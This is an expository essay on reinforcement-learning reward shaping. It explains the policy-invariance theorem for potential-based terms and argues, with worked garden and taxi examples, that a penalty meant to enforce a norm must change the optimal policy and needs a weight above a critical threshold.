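# Why a normative reward term is not reward shaping: policy invariance and rewards meant to change behaviour

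## Two reasons to add reward, and two uses of the word "shaping"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent has to work out which actions were right from the rewards alone, and some rewards arrive long after the actions that led to them.

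A designer often builds an agent's reward from more than one part. The task reward, R, defines the task, such as reaching a goal or keeping a pole upright. The designer may then include an added term, F, so that the agent learns from the sum R + F. Some designers add F because the agent is slow to find the best way of doing the task. Others add it because the best way according to R alone would hurt someone or break something, and they want a different way to come out best. Both groups call this "reward shaping". The shared name is unfortunate, because an added term is a safe learning aid when it is mathematically guaranteed not to change which behaviour is best, and a term with that guarantee can't serve the second purpose.

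### A robot and a flowerbed

The usual formal model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) lists its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state (possibly with some randomness), a reward function, and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

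A robot is at one side of a garden, and its goal is at the other. It can cross a flowerbed, which takes two moves (onto the bed, then off it to the goal), or walk round by a path, which takes three. Reaching the goal earns 10, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9.

The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of the rewards with each later step multiplied once more by the discount factor:

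G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The reward for the first move counts in full, the second is multiplied by 0.9, and the third by 0.81. Crossing the flowerbed therefore returns 0.9 × 10 = 9, and walking round it returns 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, so here it crosses the flowerbed.

The two routes have different returns only because of the discount. In a short task like this one, γ could also be 1, and both routes would then return 10. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, says the discount keeps the return finite when the interaction might go on forever, and puts more weight on early rewards, which generally pushes the agent to reach its goals quickly. He also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Under that interpretation, the robot has a one-in-ten risk of stopping after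 each move, and taking the path exposes it to that risk one extra time. The designer picks both γ and R, so "crossing is best" is a result of those two choices together, neither of which takes the flowers into account.

The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing optimally from then on. At the start, stepping onto the bed has value 9 and stepping onto the path has value 8.1. From the bed, moving to the goal has value 10. By the Bellman equation, the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the best value available in the next state (averaged over the possible next states if the outcome is random). For the step onto the bed, that gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

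Given the action values, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest value in every state. Actions can tie for the highest value. If the path also took two moves, both routes would return 9, and a robot could take either and still be optimal. There can therefore be several optimal policies, and Murphy points out that they all share the same values. Policy invariance means that an added term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

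### Why designers add to the task reward

The robot starts without a map or the numbers above. A common kind of learner keeps an estimate of every action value, all zero at first. After each move, it shifts the estimate for that move towards the reward it just received plus γ times its estimate for the next move. Suppose the robot steps onto the bed and from there reaches the goal by chance. The estimate for the last move rises towards 10. The estimate for the step onto the bed stays at zero, because that step earned nothing and the estimates for everything beyond it were still zero at the time. Some of the 10 passes back one step only on a later visit.

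This delay hardly matters when the route is two moves long. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, uses a grid of 20 by 20 cells with the goal in the corner opposite the start and zero reward on the way. An untrained agent there needs about forty moves in useful directions, mixed with any number of useless ones, before it receives any reward. Murphy uses the term sparse reward for tasks like this, where the reward is zero for almost all states and actions. In the worst case, according to Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024), an agent that behaves at random may never achieve the task, and then it has nothing to learn from.

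An agent can also stop exploring too early. If the robot first reaches the goal by the path, its estimate for that route will rise to 8.1 while its estimate for the bed is still zero. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will walk round the bed every time.

Many of the remedies available to designers add a term to the reward. An exploration bonus rewards the agent for trying unfamiliar states or actions. In the version Murphy describes, the bonus is large when the agent has seldom taken that action in that state, so it fades with experience. Another remedy is to reward progress, for instance by giving the robot a little reward for each move that brings it nearer to the goal. Parr gives the example of an agent balancing a pole on a moving cart. If the only reward is a penalty for crashing, all the other states look equivalent until the effect of the crash has spread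 back through the agent's estimates. A term that depends on how far the pole leans from upright quickly gives the agent evidence that tipping over is bad.

Each of these aids, if it works as hoped, gets the robot onto the flowerbed sooner. The robot that had settled on the path stayed off the flowers only because it had never tried going through them.

Now suppose that somebody cares about the flowers and adds a term to the reward, say −2 for stepping onto the bed. Crossing now returns −2 + 9 = 7 and walking round still returns 8.1, so walking round is now the optimal policy. A normative term, N, is one that a designer adds to make norm-breaking behaviour non-optimal even where the task reward favours it.

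The designer adds both the progress reward and the penalty to R. An agent that keeps exploring will eventually find the 9 without the progress reward, so that reward only saves training time. The penalty is needed however long training lasts, because without it, the robot tramples more reliably the better it learns.

People also have to judge the two by different results. Adamczyk and colleagues, whose added term is a learning aid, trained agents on 40 Atari games for ten million steps and compared their learning curves, measured by game score. By that kind of measure the flowerbed penalty fails, because it lowers the robot's task return from a possible 9 to 8.1, but the person who wrote the penalty wants that loss.

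### From pigeons to reward functions

The word "shaping" comes from animal training, and in particular from the psychologist B. F. Skinner. His 1938 book contained studies of successive approximation, in which the trainer rewards whatever comes closest to the wanted behaviour and then requires something slightly closer. Harutyunyan and colleagues trace the term at least to that book, and they tell the familiar story that Skinner got a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it.

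Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, concludes that Skinner first shaped a response by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. That day a pigeon learned to swat a small wooden ball down a miniature bowling alley, as Peterson describes in his earlier article *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001). Skinner's rats of 1938 had received their rewards from an automatic apparatus. Peterson also reports that the word "shaping" first appeared in print in 1951, in Skinner's *Scientific American* article on how to teach animals.

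The following year, a magazine writer brought Skinner a young Dalmatian and asked him to make it run up a wall. Skinner put horizontal stripes on the wall and rewarded the dog for lifting its head to one stripe, then to progressively higher ones. The reward was a camera flash, which the dog had learned to associate with meat. As the dog improved, Skinner stopped rewarding it for reaching the lower stripes. The training took twenty minutes. Parr describes the same procedure for teaching a dog to fetch slippers, where the first treats come for just going into the closet and the last ones only for bringing the slippers back. If the trainer kept rewarding visits to the closet, the dog might keep going there without ever fetching the slippers.

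Designers of learning programs usually leave the intermediate rewards in place. They write F once and add it to R throughout training. Parr remarks that constantly adjusting the reward may be practical, even satisfying, with a pet or a child, but doubts that it is practical or desirable with an algorithm. So "shaping" in reinforcement learning mostly lacks the trainer who watches and withdraws the intermediate rewards. Because F is permanent, it is part of the return that the optimal policy maximises, unlike a temporary reward for low jumps, which the dog eventually stops receiving.

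Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, took the idea of shaping from behavioural psychology, as a series of easier problems that build up to the hard one. They set an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward indefinitely. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, responded with a theorem about which added terms avoid such side effects. For a move from state s to state s', adding a term of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where the potential function Φ assigns a number to each state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Such a term is called potential-based shaping.

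### The loose use and the strict use

After the theorem, some authors kept the wide meaning of "shaping" and others narrowed it. In the wide sense, shaping is any reward that a designer adds to the task reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues give R' = R + F as the "most general form" of reward shaping, with no condition on F, although their own method is designed to preserve the optimal policies. Murphy also starts from an arbitrary F, warns that it can affect the optimal policy, and presents the potential-based form as a special case that is guaranteed not to. The abstract of *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, on simulated two-legged walking, describes shaping as an artificial increment to the task reward, positive or negative, that serves "to encourage or discourage behaviors". By that description, a penalty for trampling flowers counts as shaping.

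In the strict use, only terms that keep the optimal policies count as shaping. Adamczyk and colleagues note in a footnote that the literature sometimes applies "reward shaping" to arbitrary changes of the reward function, and say they will use "shaping" only for the potential-based kind. Parr's view is similar: a shaping reward should leave the optimal policy the same and in some way make the problem easier to solve. The flowerbed penalty of 2 fails the first of these requirements because it changes the optimal policy, as its designer intended.

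An older sense of "shaping" fits neither use. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people train agents by signalling approval and disapproval, and a footnote explains that they use "shaping" as animal trainers do. They add that reinforcement-learning researchers more often restrict the word to methods that combine the extra signal with the environment's reward. Their own system leaves out the environment's reward, so the trainer alone determines which behaviour is best, which is very far from policy invariance.

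Readers can usually tell from context which meaning an author intends, but they may still apply a result about one meaning to the other. For example, someone reads that reward shaping does not change the optimal policy, which is true in the strict sense. They then add a penalty for harm and call it reward shaping, which is correct in the loose sense, and wrongly conclude that the penalty does not change the optimal policy. If that were so, the penalty could not stop a harmful policy from being optimal, and a robot that learned perfectly could go on doing the harm.

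A term's purpose does not determine its mathematical form, so one has to examine both. Suppose a designer who isn't thinking about the flowers gives the robot a one-off bonus of 1 for stepping from the start onto the path, as a hint, because paths tend to lead somewhere. Walking round now returns 1 + 8.1 = 9.1, against 9 for crossing the flowerbed, so the hint has changed which route is best. This change saves the flowers, but if the path had run through a nursery bed and the shortcut over bare gravel, the same kind of hint could have ruined them. Conversely, a designer who cares a great deal about the flowers might give the flowerbed state a low potential and add the corresponding potential-based term. The theorem applies to that term whatever its purpose, so crossing the bed remains optimal.

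## The theorem: which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged

Ng and colleagues consider an environment with finitely many states. They let F depend on everything about a move: the state s, the action a and the next state s'. F is potential-based if, for some potential function Φ,

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every move the agent can make. The action is absent from the right-hand side, so two actions that lead from s to the same s' must earn the same added reward.

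If F is potential-based, R + F and R have exactly the same optimal policies, whatever the task reward R and the transition probabilities are (sufficiency). If F is not potential-based, then for some task reward and transition probabilities, no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R (necessity).

The sufficiency result is older than the 1999 paper. The course notes *Reward Shaping*, updated in March 2025, credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method". They say Ng and colleagues proved it again and added a partial converse.

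### Why the potentials cancel

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The added term by itself contributes this much to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁). The second bracket, once multiplied by its γ, contains −γΦ(s₁), and the two cancel. The same happens to Φ(s₂), Φ(s₃) and every later potential, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T moves only two terms remain:

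γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first of these terms. If the task ends, the designer sets the final state's potential to zero, which also removes that term. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot change because it is in s₀ before it chooses anything.

Chance makes no difference. When an action has several possible outcomes, each possible sequence of states from s has its return shifted by −Φ(s), so the average shifts by −Φ(s) too. Every action value in a state therefore moves by the same amount:

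Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The best action stays the best, and tied actions stay tied. This holds for the values of any policy, not just an optimal one. The *Reward Shaping* notes conclude from this that a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. If it fell short of the best return by 0.5 before shaping, it falls short by 0.5 afterwards.

Ng and colleagues prove sufficiency through the Bellman equation instead. They subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q*, then add and subtract γΦ(s') on the right. The result, with E for the average over possible next states, is

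Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

where the maximum is over the next action a'. This is the Bellman equation for a problem whose reward is R + F, with Q* − Φ in the place of the action values. So Q* − Φ must be the optimal action values of the shaped problem.

To check this with numbers in the garden example, suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 5 at the flowerbed, 1 at the first state along the path, 5 at the second, and 0 at the goal.

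| Move | Task reward | Added term | Sum | Discount weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to flowerbed | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Flowerbed to goal | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| **Crossing** | | | | | **9** |
| Start to path, first state | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| First to second path state | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 3.15 |
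| Second path state to goal | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 | 0.81 | 4.05 |
| **Walking round** | | | | | **8.1** |

Both returns are the same as without shaping because the start has potential 0. If the start had potential 2, they would be 7 and 6.1, still 0.9 apart. Shaping has changed only when the robot receives the reward. It now gets 4.5 for its first step onto the bed, long before it has learned where the goal is, and a deduction on the last move offsets this.

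The same repayment stops the robot from profiting by going in circles. If it steps onto the bed and back to the start, it earns 4.5 and then loses 5, discounted to 4.5, so the round trip earns nothing. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent could collect reward by circling because it was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away.

### Why no other form will do

The necessity half needs a recipe: given any F that is not potential-based, build an environment in which F does damage. Three states are enough. From s the agent can go straight to the end of the task, or it can go to s' first and then to the end. Leave the task reward out for a moment and compare what F pays on the two routes:

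Δ = F(s, s') + γF(s', end) − F(s, end)

For a potential-based term with Φ(end) = 0, Δ is γΦ(s') − Φ(s) − γΦ(s') + Φ(s), which is zero. Conversely, if Δ is zero for every s and s', setting Φ(s) = −F(s, end) gives F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is the potential-based form. So if F is not potential-based, Δ is nonzero for some pair of states.

Take such a pair, and let the task reward be −Δ/2 for the move from s to s' and zero for everything else. According to R, going through s' is worth −Δ/2 and going straight to the end is worth 0. According to R + F, going through s' is better than going straight by −Δ/2 + Δ = Δ/2. The two differences have opposite signs, so F has reversed the best choice. (An F that pays differently for two actions with the same outcome falls to the same trick: put half of the difference, with its sign reversed, into the task reward.)

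The flowerbed penalty of 2 gives Δ = −2 when s is the start, s' is the bed and the goal is the end. Under the recipe, stepping onto the bed then earns a task reward of 1. Without the penalty, going via the bed is better because it earns 1, while avoiding it earns 0. The penalty lowers the total for going via the bed to −1, which makes avoiding it better.

But the garden has no move straight from start to goal, and its task reward is not the one in the recipe. The necessity half of the theorem guarantees only that a term outside the potential-based form changes the optimal policy in some environment, not necessarily in this one. If the penalty for the bed were 0.5 instead of 2, crossing would return 8.5 and walking round 8.1, so crossing would still be optimal. Ng and colleagues make the same qualification in the abstract of the 1999 paper, where they write that any change outside the potential-based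 form "may yield suboptimal policies" if the designer assumes nothing more about the decision process.

This "may" is easy to overlook. Only potential-based terms are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every environment, but other terms can still preserve it in a particular case, such as one robot in one garden.

The same abstract also lists multiplying the task reward by a positive number among the changes that preserve optimal policies, which seems to contradict the necessity result. Doubling the task reward R is the same as adding a term F equal to R, and such an F is usually not potential-based. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns terms that preserve optimal policies for every task reward, while this F was copied from one particular R. If F stays fixed and the task reward changes, the optimal policies may change.

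### What partial knowledge of the environment buys

The 1999 proof of necessity assumes that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so any action might take the agent from any state to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) points out that this includes "teleportation" between distant parts of a grid. Designers usually know more than this. A designer who knows that the robot moves on a grid, and is unsure only about where the walls are, could hope that more kinds of F become safe once impossible moves are ruled out.

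Knowing which moves are possible mostly does not widen the choice of added rewards F that leave the best behaviour unchanged. Jenner and colleagues represent the designer's knowledge as a graph with an arrow for each move that might be possible. The real environment may lack some of these arrows but has no others. They call F optimality-preserving if it leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every task reward and every environment that fits the graph. They prove that such an F must still be potential-based if the graph has what they call distinguishing actions. This means that whenever arrows lead from one state to two different next states, two different actions can produce those moves, so the agent might be able to control where it goes.

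The proof starts with a task reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, so if F preserves optimal policies, every policy must also be optimal when F is the only reward. With distinguishing actions, for any two endless routes from the same state, some environment that fits the graph lets the agent follow either route with certainty. Neither route can be better than the other, so F must give the same discounted total on both. This total therefore depends only on the starting state and can be written T(s). For a move from s to s', T(s) = F(s, s') + γT(s'), and choosing Φ(s) = −T(s) recovers the form F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

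Knowing the whole map of the garden does not help the designer. A penalty of 2 for the bed adds −2 to one route and 0 to the other, so it is not potential-based on this map and must change the best behaviour for some task reward. The original reward of 10 for reaching the goal is one such task reward.

The smaller penalty of 0.5 is harmless because the task reward puts the two routes 0.9 apart. So adding a term outside the potential-based form while keeping the optimal policy generally requires knowing how large such differences are. The exception is a place where the agent has no control. Suppose the robot has only one available action at the start, and the wind determines whether it lands on the left or the right half of the bed. A bonus for landing on the left doesn't fit the potential-based form, but it can't change what the robot does, because the robot has no choice to make. Jenner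 and colleagues leave open whether the potential-based form is still necessary under assumptions weaker than theirs.

### Conditions of the guarantee

Everything rests on the cancellation, and the cancellation can fail in a few ways.

*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) specifies that the discount factor in F must equal the one the agent learns with. If F uses γ' while the agent discounts by γ, each move leaves an uncancelled term (γ' − γ)Φ(s'), and the sum of these terms depends on which states the agent visits.

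The potential must also be zero wherever the task ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, sums the added rewards for a task that ends after N moves and finds the remainder γᴺΦ(s_N). The agent's choices determine which final state it reaches and, when γ is below 1, how much the delay discounts the remainder. Grześ thinks the 1999 paper did not settle this point. It left F undefined for moves out of a goal state, which is reasonable because there are no such moves, but the goal's potential still enters the reward for the move into the goal. He also rejects his own earlier remedy of setting F to zero on the final move. That only shifts the problem back one state, because nothing then cancels the potential of the state before the goal.

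Training runs often stop after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent has reached a goal. Under Grześ's rule, the potential of the last state then counts as zero for that run, though the same state can have its usual potential in a run that passes through it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the rule and apply it to a seemingly harmless change, adding a constant c to every reward. This is potential-based shaping with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state. In a task without an end, it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In a task with terminal states, it gives those states a nonzero potential, so the optimal policy can change.

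With infinitely many states, the potential must also be bounded, as Jenner and colleagues explain. Otherwise Φ(s_T) might grow as fast as γᵀ shrinks, and the remainder would not go to zero. With finitely many states, the potential is always bounded.

If a designer breaks one of these conditions, a term meant only to help learning can change which behaviour is best. When several agents learn at the same time, even correct shaping can affect which of several stable outcomes they reach.

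### Potentials that change over time, or depend on the action

A designer may want to revise Φ while the agent is learning, for instance because a program is working out the potentials from the agent's own experience. Some researchers had thought that the agent could not settle on a policy until the potentials had settled. Devlin and Kudenko proved otherwise. They give the potential a time as well as a state:

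F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

where t is the moment the agent arrived in s and t' the moment it arrives in s'. The sum telescopes exactly as before and leaves −Φ(s₀, t₀). Each potential has to be read once, on arrival, and the same number then subtracted on departure. If the designer looked up a fresh value for s at the moment of leaving it, the pairs would no longer cancel. With the arrival rule in force, the potentials need never settle at all, and in their experiments Devlin and Kudenko used random potentials that kept changing throughout.

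Making the potential depend on the action is more delicate. It is tempting, because advice often comes in that form ("turn right here"), and Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced such potentials in 2003. The added term becomes γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), and its sum telescopes to −Φ(s, a). The action values are now

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

and the shift differs from one action to the next, so the order of the actions can change. To get the original order back, the agent must add the potential again when it chooses, and take the action with the highest Q'(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

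Suppose the designer recommends crossing the bed by giving that first step a potential of 2, with every other potential at zero. Once the robot has learned the shaped values, crossing is worth 9 − 2 = 7 and walking round is worth 8.1. A robot that picks the higher value goes round, although both the advice and the task reward favour crossing. If it adds the 2 back before choosing, it compares 9 with 8.1 and crosses.

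Harutyunyan and colleagues developed a method that turns arbitrary advice into a potential that the agent learns as it goes. They argued that the agent could skip the correction if the learned potential started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is wrong. The sum that begins at time t telescopes to minus the potential at time t, so the agent must add back the current potential, which has usually moved away from zero by then, even if it started there. Harutyunyan is a co-author of the 2020 paper.

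Behboudian and colleagues repeated the original experiments and confirmed that good advice made the agent learn faster. They also tested whether the advice could leave the agent with a worse policy, which the original experiments had not done, and found that it could. Adding the proper correction preserved the optimal policy, so the guarantee does extend to potentials that depend on actions. With the correction, however, good advice no longer sped up learning in their tests. They instead recommended a method that pushes the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces the push to zero.

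### Shaping as a first guess

For ordinary potentials, fixed in time and attached to states, there is another way to see why shaping leaves the optimal policy alone. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two learners. Both use Q-learning, which after each move shifts its estimate Q(s, a) by a fraction α of the error

r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

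where r is the reward just received. One learner gets the shaping term on top of r and starts with all its estimates at zero. The other gets no shaping, and its estimates for each state start at Φ(s).

Suppose both robots cross the flowerbed with α = 0.5 and the potentials used earlier. On the first step, the shaped robot computes an error of 4.5 + 0 − 0 and raises its estimate from 0 to 2.25. The unshaped robot receives no reward, but its estimate for the bed is already 5, so its error is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and its estimate also rises from 0 to 2.25. On the second step, the shaped robot's error is 10 − 5 = 5, and its estimate rises from 0 to 2.5. The unshaped robot's error is also 10 − 5 = 5, but the 5 subtracted here is its old estimate, which rises to 7.5.

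Wiewiora proves by induction that, given the same experiences, the two learners make the same updates for as long as they learn, and their estimates for every action in a state always differ by exactly Φ(s). Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions, including those with random exploration, depend only on differences between the estimates for different actions, so the two learners also act alike under these rules.

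The potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is. Each update replaces part of that guess with what the agent has experienced. Q-learning reaches the right values from any starting estimates, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks suitably, so policy invariance is unsurprising. Wiewiora advises anyone who keeps a separate estimate for every state and action to skip the shaping and use the potentials as starting values. He sees more use for shaping where the states are continuous.

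The equivalence does not hold for potentials that change during training. Devlin and Kudenko show that no choice of starting estimates reproduces the behaviour of an agent whose potentials change, because the estimates are set before those changes occur. With one agent, the difference affects how it explores but not what it finally learns.

If the potential is a guess at a state's value, the best guess is the true optimal value, V*(s), which Ng and colleagues suggest approximating. In the garden, V* is 9 at the start, 10 on the bed, 9 and 10 along the path, and 0 at the goal, where nothing more can be earned. With these potentials, every move has a combined reward of 0 except the first step onto the path, which gets 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9. The full disadvantage of the longer route appears in that step, at the only point where the robot has a choice. A designer who knew V* would have no need to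 train the robot. For a grid in which moves succeed only 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues roughly approximated V* as minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

A poorly chosen potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites results showing that a learner whose starting estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal, whereas with optimistic estimates in a deterministic environment the time is only polynomial. Even a sensible potential can penalise a good move. Müller and Kudenko point out that, when potentials are positive, a small increase in potential produces a *negative* added term, because the discount outweighs the gain. At γ = 0.9, a robot leaving a state with potential 5 must reach one with potential above about 5.56 for the added term to be positive.

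Another experiment used the ideal potential, V* itself, on a 25 by 25 grid. With all initial estimates at zero, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took much longer to stabilise. With initial estimates of −1 or 1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. The theorem guarantees only that the optimal policy is the same in all these runs.

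## What a normative term is for, and why it cannot be potential-based

A designer who penalises the robot for stepping onto the flowerbed wants crossing to stop being the best route. A designer who uses potential-based shaping relies on a proof that the best route stays the best. No single added term can give both of them what they want, and the argument for this needs only two premises:

1. A normative term must make non-optimal some policy that breaks the norm and is optimal for the task reward.
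2. A potential-based term never makes an optimal policy non-optimal, in any environment.

Therefore no potential-based term can do the work of a normative term.

The first premise follows from the term's purpose. If the path were the shorter route, a robot that learned its task perfectly would stay off the flowers without a penalty. People need the penalty when trampling would otherwise earn an equal or higher return. If the returns are equal, even a tiny penalty makes the path the better route, whereas potential-based shaping would leave the two routes equally good.

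The second premise is the sufficiency half of the theorem of Ng and colleagues. The argument does not use the necessity half. A term that is not potential-based can still fail as a norm because it is too small or rewards the wrong thing, as a bonus for stepping onto the flowerbed would.

Designers often run into this constraint because they usually try to produce ethical behaviour through the reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews research on reinforcement-learning agents meant to behave ethically, and sorts it by the part of the learning system that researchers changed. It lists 22 works that change the reward function and eight that change the policy function, the next largest group.

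### The charge and the refund

A designer might try to write the norm against trampling flowers as a potential of −2 for the flowerbed and 0 for every other state. The table compares this with a plain penalty of 2 for stepping onto the bed.

| | Task reward alone | With a plain penalty of 2 | With a potential of −2 on the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added on the move from start to flowerbed | – | −2 | 0.9 × (−2) − 0 = −1.8 |
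| Added on the move from flowerbed to goal | – | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − (−2) = +2 |
| Return for crossing | 9 | −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 | −1.8 + 0.9 × 12 = 9 |
| Return for walking round | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The penalty for entering the bed is 2 in one version and 1.8 in the potential-based version. But the potential-based version also gives the robot a reward of 2 when it leaves the bed. That reward comes one move later, so at the start it is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which exactly cancels the penalty. Crossing still returns 9 and is still the best route.

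A harsher potential doesn't help. With −1000 on the bed, the robot loses 900 when it steps in and gains 1000 when it steps out, which is worth 900 at the start. The penalty also cancels if the robot never steps out. With −2 on the bed, each move it stays there earns 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. Once discounted, these rewards add up to 1.8, which equals the penalty for stepping in.

Rewarding the robot for taking the path fails in the same way. If the first path state has a potential of 2, the robot gains 1.8 when it steps onto the path and loses 2 on the next move. Discounted to the start, that loss is 1.8, which cancels the gain, so walking round still returns 8.1.

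The plain penalty works because nothing later in the route cancels it. Later shaping terms would cancel the potential-based penalty unless the designer broke one of the theorem's conditions, for instance by leaving a nonzero potential on the state where the task ends.

### If the task reward was only a proxy

Few people who give a robot 10 points for crossing a garden want it to cross regardless of what it destroys. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, describe the written reward as a rough stand-in for what people care about. In the survival game they study, an agent that earns reward only for progress will strip a forest bare or kill a harmless creature for a few more points.

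This suggests an objection to the first premise. Perhaps the designer intended R + N all along, and R was an incomplete version of it. The penalty then corrects R without changing which behaviour is best by the designer's actual standard, which sounds like policy invariance.

The objection is correct that a norm can be part of what the designer wants from the start, but policy invariance concerns whether adding the term to the reward changes the optimal policies. The penalty does change them, since the robot's optimal route crosses the bed without it and goes round the bed with it. The designer's wish is the same in both cases, but the robot receives only the reward.

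Accepting the objection therefore makes N part of the task specification instead of an added term. This is a reasonable way to classify N, and it makes clear that any learning aid added later must preserve the optimal policies of R + N, not those of R. Potential-based shaping can do that. Adding the potentials of the previous section (0 at the start, 5 on the bed) to a reward that already contains the penalty leaves crossing at 7 and walking round at 8.1.

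It doesn't make N shaping. A designer can delete a potential-based term without changing which policies are optimal, but deleting the flowerbed penalty makes trampling optimal again, even if the penalty's author called it shaping.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let the penalty for stepping onto the bed be w. Crossing returns 9 − w and walking round returns 8.1, so walking round is the only optimal route once w is greater than 0.9. At exactly 0.9 the routes tie, and a robot that tramples is still optimal. This threshold is the critical weight of the norm in this garden. (A norm with a smaller weight leaves the robot on the flowers, whatever else it does to learning.)

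The number 0.9 is a fact about the whole garden, and not only about the flowers. If the path gets longer, walking round is worth less and the penalty has to be larger:

| Moves needed to walk round | Return for walking round | Critical weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 7.29 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 6.56 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 3.87 | 5.13 |

A penalty of 2 keeps the robot off the bed as long as the path takes three or four moves. If someone puts a bench across the path and lengthens it to five, the robot will cross the bed, even though the reward function hasn't changed. For the original path, the critical weight would be 9 if the goal earned 100 instead of 10. With the goal still at 10 but γ at 0.99, it would fall to about 0.1, because the detour would barely reduce the robot's discounted return. If the penalty applied when the robot left the bed instead of when it entered, discounting would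 shrink the penalty, so w would have to be more than 1.

A driving example has a much larger critical weight. It comes from Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), in which a separate component advises a learning agent about norms. The agent is a taxi in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h, and a customer is standing nearby. The norms forbid speeding and stopping on the road. Taxis are normally exempt from the ban on stopping, but a nearby parking space cancels the exemption. Alcaraz gives each action two values, one for the task and one for the norms, where −1 means a violation. The last three columns are calculated from his values as the task value plus w times the norm value.

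| Action | Task value | Norm value | Sum, w = 10 | Sum, w = 30 | Sum, w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | +100 | −1 | **90** | **70** | 50 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | +40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | +60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | **60** |
| Drive at 70 km/h | +80 | −1 | 70 | 50 | 30 |

The best lawful action is worth 60 and the best unlawful one 100, so the critical weight is 40. At a weight of 30, speeding is already worse than driving at the limit, but the taxi would still break the law by stopping in the road. A designer who had only checked for speeding would think the penalty was large enough.

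In general, to rule out a norm-breaking option, the weight must exceed the task value that option gains over the best compliant one, divided by the number of extra violations it brings. A violation that happens only sometimes can therefore need a larger weight than a certain one. In another of Alcaraz's examples, one action is worth 10 and breaks no norm, a second is worth 20 with a norm value of −1, and a third is worth 15 with a norm value of −0.2, as if it broke the norm one time in five. A weight above 10 makes the second action worse than the first, but making the third worse than the first takes a weight above 5 / 0.2 = 25.

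### Ethical-optimal policies

Requiring the robot to follow the norm doesn't specify what else it should do. It could keep the flowers safe by standing still at the start or by walking in circles on the path. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) gives a definition that rules out such policies.

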